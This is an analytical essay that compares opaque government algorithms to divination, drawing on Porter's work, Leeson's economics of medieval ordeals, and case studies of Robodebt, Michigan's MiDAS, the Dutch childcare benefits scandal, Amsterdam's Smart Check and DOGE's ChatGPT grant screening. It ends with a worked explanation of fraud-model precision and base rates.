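The historian Theodore Porter described this protection in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), long before agencies used machine learning. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". In his view, officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them and they lack the standing to rely on their own judgement.

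His main example is the United States Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936 the law allowed federal spending on flood control only if the benefits exceeded the costs. The engineers' early calculations were fairly loose. When railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies began attacking their projects, the engineers responded with increasingly detailed rules about what counted as a benefit. French state engineers made similar calculations but came from an elite corps with secure authority, so they felt freer to use their own judgement. When a parliamentary committee questioned British actuaries in 1853, they insisted that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary.

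If Porter is right, the agencies that rely most on scores will be those under the most suspicion, whereas the superstition comparison predicts they will be those with the most credulous staff. A caseworker who might face hostile tabloid coverage or a discrimination complaint has good reason to want a score in the file.

Impersonal rules have advantages for the public too. *Digital Weberianism* (Muellerleile and Robertson, 2018) draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought a bureaucracy worked best when it eliminated "love, hatred" and everything else personal from official business. An official who must follow the rules can't favour a cousin. But Weber's bureaucracy had written rules, and people could appeal against its rulings. Porter's engineers also had to show their working, and their enemies checked it line by line.

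An opaque score has the reputation of a calculation but is not open to attack in the same way. Muellerleile and Robertson argue that digital administration owes its legitimacy partly to the "relative disinterest of numbers" and partly to the distance between the experts who run the systems and the people they govern. A claimant is unlikely to meet the developer of a fraud model, just as a villager is unlikely to meet a diviner from three valleys away.

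### What opacity adds

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) examine how people talk about deep learning. Enthusiasts describe the models as more accurate than any human but admit that nobody can fully explain how they work. The accuracy is more impressive because it is mysterious, and the lack of a full explanation seems acceptable because the models work so well. They call this "enchanted determinism", because the systems appear magical while sorting people into categories as if these were fixed facts. They argue that the enchantment shields the systems' makers from accountability for the results.

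One of their cases is a study that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, taken from a dating site where people choose their own pictures. Other researchers later suggested that the model was picking up glasses, make-up and camera angles. Talk of an uncanny machine had drawn attention away from an ordinary decision about which pictures to use.

In CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, the anthropologist Rebecca Carlson and her colleagues connect this to divination. They argue that black boxes serve "ostensive detachment", which means making an answer seem to come from no one. Dice seem detached because they are random. An algorithm isn't random, but it processes so much data that no one seems to have written the answer. A company may keep the workings secret as its property, or an expert may say that the model is too complex to explain. Either way, anyone who asks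 who is responsible gets no clear answer.

They go too far when they add that accuracy is not at stake in divination, and that it mattered less than consensus and hope for medical models built during the Covid-19 pandemic. Accuracy matters to a patient whom a model wrongly rates as low-risk. Their account explains why an organisation might want a prediction it can't defend, which is a narrower and more plausible point.

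Officials can also use a published table of points to avoid responsibility, but an opaque procedure makes this easier. Someone reading the table can see that it deducts three points for a change of address and ask who decided on three.

### The people who make the choices

Real Life's *Rule by Nobody* quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that software engineers construct the data sets, set the parameters and build the models, so human values enter at every step. For a fraud score, the most important choices are the target, the data and the threshold.

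No record shows for certain who committed fraud, so a model can't learn to predict it directly, and somebody has to choose a substitute. If the developers use past refusals, the model will learn to predict what staff refuse. If they use overpayments, it will also pick out honest people who misreport their income because their hours change every week. Convictions are more reliable, but they are few and come only from cases a prosecutor thought worth bringing.

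Researchers and agencies often choose data because it is convenient. Carlson interviewed a Japanese researcher who trained a model to predict diagnosis, age and sex from chest X-rays, largely because those labels came with the images. "One of the reasons to do such research is there is information," he said. An agency does much the same when it builds a model from whatever is in its files. If the files include postcodes, the model may treat people differently by race even though nobody entered race as a variable.

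The threshold may depend on staffing. Suppose an agency's investigators can handle 500 claims a week, and a manager sets the threshold so that the system flags 500. The agency then hires more investigators, raising its capacity to 800, and the manager lowers the threshold to match. Another 300 people a week come under suspicion without any change in their claims.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because nobody in it can be held responsible, and Adam Clair, writing in the magazine Real Life, applies the phrase to algorithms. The phrase describes how the system looks to a claimant, but people inside the agency chose the label and set the threshold, and the agency probably has a record of those decisions. It could publish their names or job titles without revealing the model's weights, which would give the claimant someone to argue with.

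### Medieval ordeals

In the examples so far, detachment has mainly benefited the people in charge. The economist Peter Leeson makes the best case that a baseless belief can also serve justice. He studies the ordeal, which European courts used from the ninth to the thirteenth century when they had no good evidence of guilt or innocence. A defendant might have to pull a ring out of boiling water or carry a red-hot iron for nine paces. A priest bandaged the hand and inspected it three days later. People believed that God would protect the innocent and let the guilty burn.

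Leeson, in *Ordeals*, imagines a man named Frithogar, whose neighbour accuses him of stealing an animal. Say that confessing or settling would cost Frithogar 5, failing the ordeal would cost him 10, and passing would cost nothing. If he believes that his chance of failing is q, then he expects the ordeal to cost 10q. He will confess if

10q > 5, that is, if q > 1/2.

If Frithogar believes in God's judgement and is guilty, he thinks the boiling water will almost certainly burn him, so he confesses. If he is innocent, he thinks it almost certainly won't, so he agrees to put his arm in. The priest sees him agree, concludes that he is innocent, and makes sure that the water isn't hot enough to burn him. The court reaches the correct verdict because Frithogar holds a false belief about ordeals, and his passing confirms that belief for everyone.

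Leeson also considers defendants with doubts. Let b be the probability they give to the idea that God decides, and g the share of people undergoing the ordeal whom priests condemn. A doubter reasons that if the ordeal is a sham, his chance of failing is g. A guilty man then confesses only if b + (1 − b)g > 1/2, and an innocent man accepts the ordeal only if (1 − b)g < 1/2. With the same costs as before, this gives the following limits:

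| Belief that God decides | Share priests must condemn to deter the guilty | Share at which the innocent refuse too |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | just above 0 | 100 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 29 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 44 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 0 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

In this model, everyone the priests condemn is innocent, because the guilty have already confessed. As belief weakens, the priests must condemn more of the innocent to keep the guilty afraid. Once belief is gone, no rate of condemnation will separate the guilty from the innocent.

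Leeson's best evidence is a register from Várad in Hungary, covering 1208 to 1235. Of the 208 people who completed the hot iron ordeal, 130 passed. Red-hot iron should have burned nearly all of them, so he concludes that priests rigged the test in the defendants' favour. But 78 people, or 37.5 per cent, failed, and on his theory they were innocent people who trusted the procedure. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that ordeals assigned guilt accurately. With costs of 5 and 10, priests would need to condemn that many only if people saw about a 20 per cent chance that ordeals revealed God's judgement, and Leeson says that belief was strong.

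Historians and psychologists have other objections. Mercier cites research suggesting that people could pass an ordeal without rigging. The test was whether the burned hand was infected, and infection usually shows only after the third day. In early medieval England, courts seem to have imposed ordeals mostly on people they already thought guilty. Stories of bribery and cheating were also common, so defendants had reason to doubt that the result came from God.

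In *Just one long ordeal?* (History News Network, 2010), the medievalist Jonathan Jarrett describes a case that doesn't fit Leeson's account. In 988 the monastery of Sant Cugat, near Barcelona, accused a man named Sentemir of having his brother's will burned to deprive the monks of a bequest. Sentemir was guilty, according to the court's record, but he volunteered for the ordeal of boiling water because he trusted some incantations he knew. His hand came out burned and he confessed. The verdict was supposedly God's, but one of the three men presiding over the court was the abbot of Sant Cugat, whose monastery would get the bequest if Sentemir failed.

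Jarrett, drawing on the historian Stephen White, also reports that people in eleventh-century France proposed ordeals more often than they went through with them. Proposing one was a way to delay, bluff or push the other side into a compromise. This fits Mercier and Boyer's view of such institutions as tools that people use against each other.

The core of Leeson's mechanism has some support from modern psychology. In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the "bogus pipeline", in which researchers attach people to an impressive machine and tell them it detects their true attitudes. The machine does nothing, yet people tend to admit to more prejudice and bad behaviour than on an ordinary questionnaire. A false belief can therefore make people tell the truth, at least when they have little to lose by doing so.

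### Could a secret fraud score deter in the same way?

Someone tempted to make a false claim acts on what she thinks her chance of being caught is, not on the real chance. If a successful claim would bring her £1,000 and being caught would cost her £4,000, she will expect to lose money by lying when she thinks that chance is above 20 per cent. If she believed that an agency's useless model worked, it could deter her as well as a good one.

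Threats of this kind work. In an experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues arranged for the Danish tax authority to send letters warning randomly chosen taxpayers of an audit. The recipients then declared more of the income that the authority couldn't check against reports from employers and banks. But the threat was real, and the letters didn't mention a secret score.

A fraud score also can't sort people already under suspicion, as the ordeal did when deterrence failed. Frithogar could choose whether to undergo the ordeal, and the priest learned something from his choice. Nobody asks claimants whether they agree to be scored, so the agency can't learn anything from a flag about what they know of their own guilt.

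An agency could imitate the choice offered by a medieval ordeal by inviting people it has flagged to withdraw their claims. A fraudster might well withdraw, but so might an honest woman who has lost her payslips and heard that the system often gets it wrong. If she would lose 5 by withdrawing and 10 by contesting the flag and failing, she withdraws once she thinks her chance of failing is above one half, just as the fraudster does. Unlike an innocent Christian facing an ordeal, who could expect God to know the truth, she has no reason to expect the model to judge her correctly.

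False belief is also fragile, because evidence can contradict it. Leeson mentions a man who was hanged after failing the ordeal for murder, a few weeks before his supposed victim came home. Such contradictions were rare because courts used ordeals only where evidence was unlikely to turn up. A condemned man's protests changed few minds, since a guilty man would have protested too. Claimants who say that a system flagged them wrongly face the same problem at first. But they have bank statements and appeal tribunals, and they can contact each other, so contradictions will accumulate faster than they did in medieval Hungary. If an agency flagged still more people to keep the threat credible, it would only create more contradictions.

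Ordeals ended quickly once belief in them lost its support. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part, and Denmark abolished ordeals in 1216 and England in 1219. Trial by combat, which didn't need a priest, survived in England until the fifteenth century. An agency that relies on an exaggerated reputation to deter fraud has a similar weakness, and a motive to hide its error rate from auditors. If the model catches one fraudster in four, the agency can announce that figure and still deter the woman in the example.

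### Lotteries that admit to being lotteries

Public bodies use lotteries openly, often with little complaint, even though a lottery is as impersonal as any oracle and no one can give a reason why one name was drawn and not another. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in a health insurance programme for poor adults. Nearly 90,000 signed up, so the state drew names. Because chance alone separated the winners from the losers, economists could later measure the insurance's effects by comparing the two groups.

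The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. They also keep out good reasons, so they suit cases where no good reasons remain for choosing between people. They are plainly wrong for deciding guilt or punishment. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, let a coin toss decide whether a pickpocket would spend 20 or 30 days in jail, and the state later barred him from judicial office. Friess had been completely open about the method, but an official must still use reasons when there are some to use, and the law often requires officials to give them.

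Openness does make mistakes easier to find. In December 1969 the United States held a televised lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Officials drew 366 capsules by hand, one for each possible birthday, but they hadn't mixed them properly, and capsules for the later months tended to come out first. December dates received an average draft number of about 122, compared with about 184 expected in a fair draw. Anyone could calculate this from the results printed in newspapers. After statisticians did so, officials redesigned the next draw.

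Lotteries show that impersonality and randomness aren't what make a hidden procedure objectionable. Oregon's officials didn't pretend that the draw had picked out the most deserving applicants, so losing was no judgement on an applicant. The officials had decided who could enter and how many places to offer, and they could be criticised for both.

Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 claims a month and tells everyone that it picks them at random. An honest claimant who is picked has an unpleasant few weeks, but being picked gives officials no reason to suspect her. If the agency instead picks 1,000 claims using a secret score that is no better than chance, the honest claimants go through the same investigation and also come under suspicion. If the score is better than chance, the agency can state how much better it is.

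## Government systems that failed while officials relied on them

The critics' argument depends on officials continuing to trust failing systems. Inquiries, courts and auditors have documented three cases that seem to fit: an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, a Michigan program that accused unemployed people of fraud, and a Dutch crackdown on parents who claimed childcare benefits.

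### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared old claims with the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, usually for a whole year. If a person didn't explain a difference between the two, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. For a full year, the sum was

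assumed fortnightly income = annual earnings / 26

A student who earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefit for the other half, has annual earnings of $13,000. The software averages this to $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no earnings. If each dollar above $150 reduces the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rate), the software calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in all, although she owes nothing. DHS would also add a 10 per cent penalty.

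The mistake in robodebt's income averaging could be found without a computer. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points it out for students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. In January 2017 the journalist Peter Martin explained in a newspaper column why dividing annual income by 26 kept producing false debts, and the prime minister forwarded the column to the responsible minister.

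Robodebt was nevertheless opaque to the people it affected. In the overview of its 2023 report, which the legal blog barnoldlaw reprints in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a royal commission found that the debt notices didn't explain how DHS had calculated the debt. Officials had also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Even the Cabinet approved the scheme without learning about averaging, because the officials who wrote the proposal didn't mention it. All of this opacity came from the institution rather than the formula, which a claimant who saw it could have understood in a minute.

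An early warning came in late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. Trials in 2015 showed that only about 40 per cent of people contacted DHS after receiving a letter. DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by the new year the press had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that DHS neither appealed against these rulings nor followed them. Another 114 rulings accepted averaging without considering whether it was lawful.

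One of the officials' two main answers was tradition. In January 2017 an acting head of DHS, Barry Jackson, told a minister that the department had used the approach for about 30 years. Jackson then noticed that colleagues were defending it by saying it had "always been done this way", and asked them what law allowed it. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reports in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that his question led to a hurried request for legal advice over the holidays, when most of the department's welfare law specialists were away.

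The other answer blamed the people who received the letters. A briefing drafted by DHS specialists stated that the department used averaging only when a customer chose not to engage. Like the Zande explanations for a wrong verdict, this explanation protected the method from blame when it failed, but DHS could have tested the explanation. Many letters went to addresses that were years out of date, and some people replied but only confirmed their annual earnings, unaware that DHS would average them. By late January 2017 DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

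An independent check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but his report did not address whether averaging was legal. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the royal commission found that this omission gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". Ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years.

Two people took DHS to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged earnings couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled the second case and stopped raising debts from averaged earnings alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. The whole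 package of measures had been expected to save $1.7 billion.

Compensation took much longer. A first class action settled for $112 million. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, the claimants went back to court, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In September Parliament passed a law exempting the payments from tax and income tests. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for paying them. The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

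The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. Publishing Robodebt's formula would have helped, because the flaw was visible in it. But the government already had its own lawyers' advice on income averaging, so more transparency inside the government might have made little difference.

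### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, and treated some discrepancies as evidence of lying. According to a federal appeals court, one of its methods, "income spreading", divided a person's earnings in a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who lost her job mid-quarter would appear to have hidden wages in the weeks after she left. Australia made much the same mistake two years later.

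The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer checked. If she didn't answer in time, the software could find her guilty of fraud without any employee reading the file. She might have to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from her wages or tax refund. MiDAS also searched claims going back six years.

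Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state re-examined some of them, 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* makes clear that this figure applies to cases the computer had decided alone. When the agency finished a larger review in 2017, it reported an error rate of 85 per cent for about 40,000 automated findings, and 44 per cent for about 22,600 findings in which an employee had taken some part. Findings were therefore often wrong even when a person was involved. The comparison can't show how much the employees helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

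The state's auditors had already found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings people appealed against were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but a 92 per cent failure rate should worry any agency. The auditors also found that the agency hadn't given people proper notice of the accusations, so many missed the deadline to appeal and their cases would have looked like uncontested fraud.

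The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, the year claimants began to sue. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds* quotes state legislators who said false accusations had led to foreclosures and bankruptcies. The state fought the main lawsuit, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, until 2022, when Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the victims could claim damages. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

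The settlement covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. According to the AI Incident Database, lawyers identified about 8,100 eligible people out of roughly 40,000 who had faced computer-generated accusations. The settlement averaged less than $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees.

Michigan kept using MiDAS after the scandal. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later audit found that the agency still relied heavily on the software and still hadn't programmed it correctly. This time the agency set penalties too low about half the time. In November 2026 Michigan replaced its 14-year-old unemployment system with one called MiUI. According to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026), the state wants to automate routine claims so that staff can spend more time on complicated ones.

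### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and reclaims it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 the authority used a learned model to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1, and employees checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these employees received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. For part of this period the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

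This model only helped choose whom to check, although it was opaque in the technical sense, which makes the case look like a better match for the critics' argument than Robodebt. The authority's "all or nothing" rule then ruined families, because a parent who had failed to document a few hundred euros of her own contribution could have to repay the entire allowance, often more than €10,000 a year. Many parents also came under suspicion without the model being involved, because investigators who suspected a childminding agency suspected all of its customers too.

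In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one such group of parents. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo. They could cite rulings by the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later.

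The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised most of them at least €30,000. Palmen is now the minister in charge of the redress. In September 2026 she had to intervene again to prevent further delays (Nieuws.nl, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). By then officials had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026), but many parents were still waiting for additional damages. In October the government proposed clearer deadlines for local councils that support the victims (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

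Some of the victims' children were taken into care, and the government had promised to review those decisions. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this review will not go ahead for now. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, however, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government how it will respond.

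The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims under the redress scheme. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the evidence, which includes internal warnings that senior officials and politicians ignored. At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments would come to at least €600 million, and the ministry will not ask for the money back. People assess these claims, not a risk model, so the Dutch state could ignore warnings about a failing procedure even when no opaque software was involved.

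### Belief or convenience?

Superstition, in the narrow sense, requires officials to have trusted the method, and some Robodebt officials probably did. The executive who ran the online scheme, a former police detective, knew almost nothing about averaging and passed on a defence of it that specialists had written for her. The appeal to long practice also resembles Quintus's faith in centuries of Roman observation, but it was misleading. In earlier years, a mismatch in the records had only prompted an employee to investigate, in about 20,000 cases a year. The department had averaged people's earnings in limited circumstances, often with their agreement.

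But other officials knew about the scheme's problems. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, of corruption. Hiding the objections to a method doesn't show faith in it, so these two officials were more like the witch-doctors whom the Azande suspected of trickery than like the clients who believed them.

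A savings target explains their behaviour better. The government had put the expected savings in its budget before DHS had properly tested the scheme, so any official who admitted the problem would also have been revealing a budget shortfall. The anti-corruption commission blames a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure from a senior executive, and "profound ignorance" of welfare law in the branch that designed the scheme. Officials in Michigan had a similar motive. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) notes that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. In the Netherlands, politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a fraud scandal in 2013.

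All three systems also reversed the burden of proof, which could make failure look like success. Suppose DHS writes to 100 people who owe nothing. If 40 respond, as in the trials, and prove that they were paid correctly, the software may still raise debts against the other 60. A manager who counts debts will see 60 overpayments, when the true number is zero. Véliz's unemployable job applicant is in the same position, since the only evidence about whether the decision was right comes from the decision itself. An honest manager would wrongly believe these figures and a cynical one would find them useful, so a scheme's continuation doesn't show what its managers believed.

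The Australian departments' handling of Robodebt looks more like an effort to avoid embarrassment than blind faith. They avoided tests that the system might fail, whereas the Azande put serious questions to the oracle twice because they expected a consistent answer. DHS didn't appeal against the tribunal's rulings, although a higher decision would have clarified the law. In 2018 DSS received draft advice from outside solicitors that averaging was unlawful, and left the advice in draft. DHS also commissioned a report from the consultants PwC but never took delivery of the final version. The anti-corruption commission concluded that the likely reason was fear of a leak, since the minister had already seen the same findings in a slide presentation.

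The evidence doesn't prove that every official was cynical. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement, he called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but found little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known it was unlawful. He thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Ignorance, deadlines and wishful thinking can keep a bad system going without superstition or a plot. The critics' argument may only require that the agencies had no good grounds for their decisions and that nobody took responsibility for them.

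### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from the childcare scandal. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look before the first payment. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw got access to the model and published a detailed account in June 2025.

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. They left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious substitutes for ethnicity such as postcodes. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including total assets and earlier benefit claims. They also chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

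score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve showing how much one fact raises or lowers the score. Unlike the Dutch tax officials, a caseworker could therefore see why the model had picked an application.

The city then measured bias by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. For example, flagging 80 of every 1,000 honest applicants with a foreign nationality and 50 of every 1,000 honest Dutch applicants would burden the first group more. The first version did wrongly flag foreign nationals more often, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. In response, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which investigators had found errors by people from a non-Western background, and more weight to similar cases involving people from a Western background. This removed the difference between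 Dutch and foreign nationals on the old data.

In 2023 the city tried the model on almost 1,600 real applications over three months. This time the bias ran in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. Chance may explain part of this, because only a minority of those applications led to an investigation. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000.

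An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from the beginning, and its members could fairly say that the city had spent a lot of money to learn what they had already told it. Ending the project also left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and they have biases too. But Amsterdam compared the model with its existing practice before relying on it, and accepted the result. The superstition comparison doesn't fit an agency that does this, whatever kind of model it uses.

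### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In spring 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, searched the grants of the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. They were looking for links to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which the administration opposed. Scholarly associations sued, and documents and testimony from the case became public in early 2026.

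Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI, with a yes or no and an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI in his request, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. One grant would have paid for a new heating and cooling system at a museum in North Carolina. ChatGPT's explanation for linking it to DEI was that better preservation would help the museum reach diverse audiences.

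Checking ChatGPT's answers would have been easy. The agency's own staff had already reviewed the grants, often reaching different conclusions, and someone could have read 50 descriptions and counted how often ChatGPT was wrong. Instead, Fox defended some of its stranger answers under oath. He argued, for example, that a film about Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust was related to DEI because it focused on women from a particular minority.

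The agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. DOGE staff prepared and sent the cancellation letters under the acting chairman's name. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to a group of authors, finding that the government had probably punished them for their views.

The case resembles divination because an official put a vague question to ChatGPT, a machine he didn't understand, and acted on its answer. But DOGE cancelled nearly all the grants that the agency had made under the previous president, so ChatGPT's answers may have changed few outcomes. Officials seem to have used it to justify a decision that people had largely made already. This supports the claim that such systems shift responsibility more than it supports the claim that officials believe in them.

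The table compares all five cases on three signs of superstition.

| Case | Did officials explain failures away? | Was there an independent check? | Did officials disown responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, by citing tradition and blaming recipients | Yes, but officials ignored tribunal rulings and misled the Ombudsman | Largely, by making recipients disprove their debts |
| MiDAS | Little evidence either way | Not before the accusation, though auditors found problems later | Yes, by letting software make fraud findings alone |
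| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, by citing the law and the fight against fraud | Yes, but the highest administrative court upheld the harsh rule until 2019 | Largely, by treating the rule as unavoidable |
| Humanities grants | Yes, at least in testimony | Not before the cancellations | Partly, since DOGE chose the grants and the letters carried the chairman's name |
| Smart Check | No | Yes, a live trial and outside criticism | No, a named official ended the project |

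## Tested accuracy: where the comparison breaks down and where it holds

The main reply to the superstition comparison is that people can check a model's predictions without understanding the model, and that some opaque models predict well. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after counting its errors, and other agencies can count errors too. This is a good reply, but test results are easy to misread, and a bad model can sometimes test well.

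### Reading the test results of a fraud model

Developers usually validate a model on past cases that they set aside before training. A stricter test uses cases from a later period, because an agency will use the model on future claims.

A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 2 per cent commit fraud (the base rate). Its model flags 60 per cent of the fraudsters (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of the honest claimants (its false positive rate).

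| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 4,900 | 6,100 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 93,100 | 93,900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 19.7 per cent here (1,200 out of 6,100), so about four in five of the people it flags are innocent. If the agency picked 6,100 people at random, it would expect to find 122 fraudsters. The model finds about ten times as many, and nobody has shown anything similar for a poison oracle.

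An official who hears that the model "catches 60 per cent" may assume that 60 per cent of flagged people are guilty, which confuses sensitivity with precision. Precision also depends on the base rate. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same s and f, precision is 57 per cent when one claimant in ten is a fraudster and below 6 per cent when one in two hundred is. A supplier might test the model on a sample in which half the cases are fraudulent, a convenient mix for training. It could then truthfully report that 92 per cent of flags were correct, but the agency that bought the model would find that only 20 per cent were.

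Overall accuracy is even less informative. The model classifies 94.3 per cent of claimants correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

The harm to the 4,900 honest people depends on what a flag leads to. If an employee just rereads the file, most of them will never notice. If the agency stops their payments, as many as 4,900 may be unable to pay their rent. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest people. If the model then caught 40 per cent of fraudsters and flagged 1 per cent of honest claimants, the agency would flag 800 guilty people and 980 innocent ones, and it would miss 1,200 frauds instead of 800.

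### Reliability without understanding

The reliabilist defence of unexplained methods now has a version for computers. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. They list four sources of evidence that a program is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check the program against known solutions and against the world;
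- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts.

None of these requires anyone to follow the program's steps. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) extend the theory to medical AI and argue that explanations can't replace evidence of reliability. An explanation of a black box often comes from a second program that approximates it, and a doctor needs a reason to trust that program too.

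The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case from the history of medicine. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Surgeons, meanwhile, harmed breast cancer patients by removing as much tissue as possible, because they were confident in a theory that implied this would stop the disease coming back. They continued until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", and concludes that regulators should limit each medical AI system to the tasks it has been tested on.

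The surgeons had a causal explanation for their operation, and it helped to keep a needlessly drastic procedure in use. That is a serious problem for the view that superstition comes from a lack of causal explanation. But the analogy with medicine also sets a demanding standard. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, because regulators require trials and most candidates fail at some stage. Few agencies test their fraud models in a comparable way. If they did, many of the models would probably fail.

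*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. The imaginary fraud model exposes a difficulty in this theory. The model seems reliable because 94 per cent of all its outputs are right, but 80 per cent of its flags are wrong. An official therefore has no justification for believing that a flagged woman is a fraudster, but can justifiably believe that there is about a one in five chance that she is.

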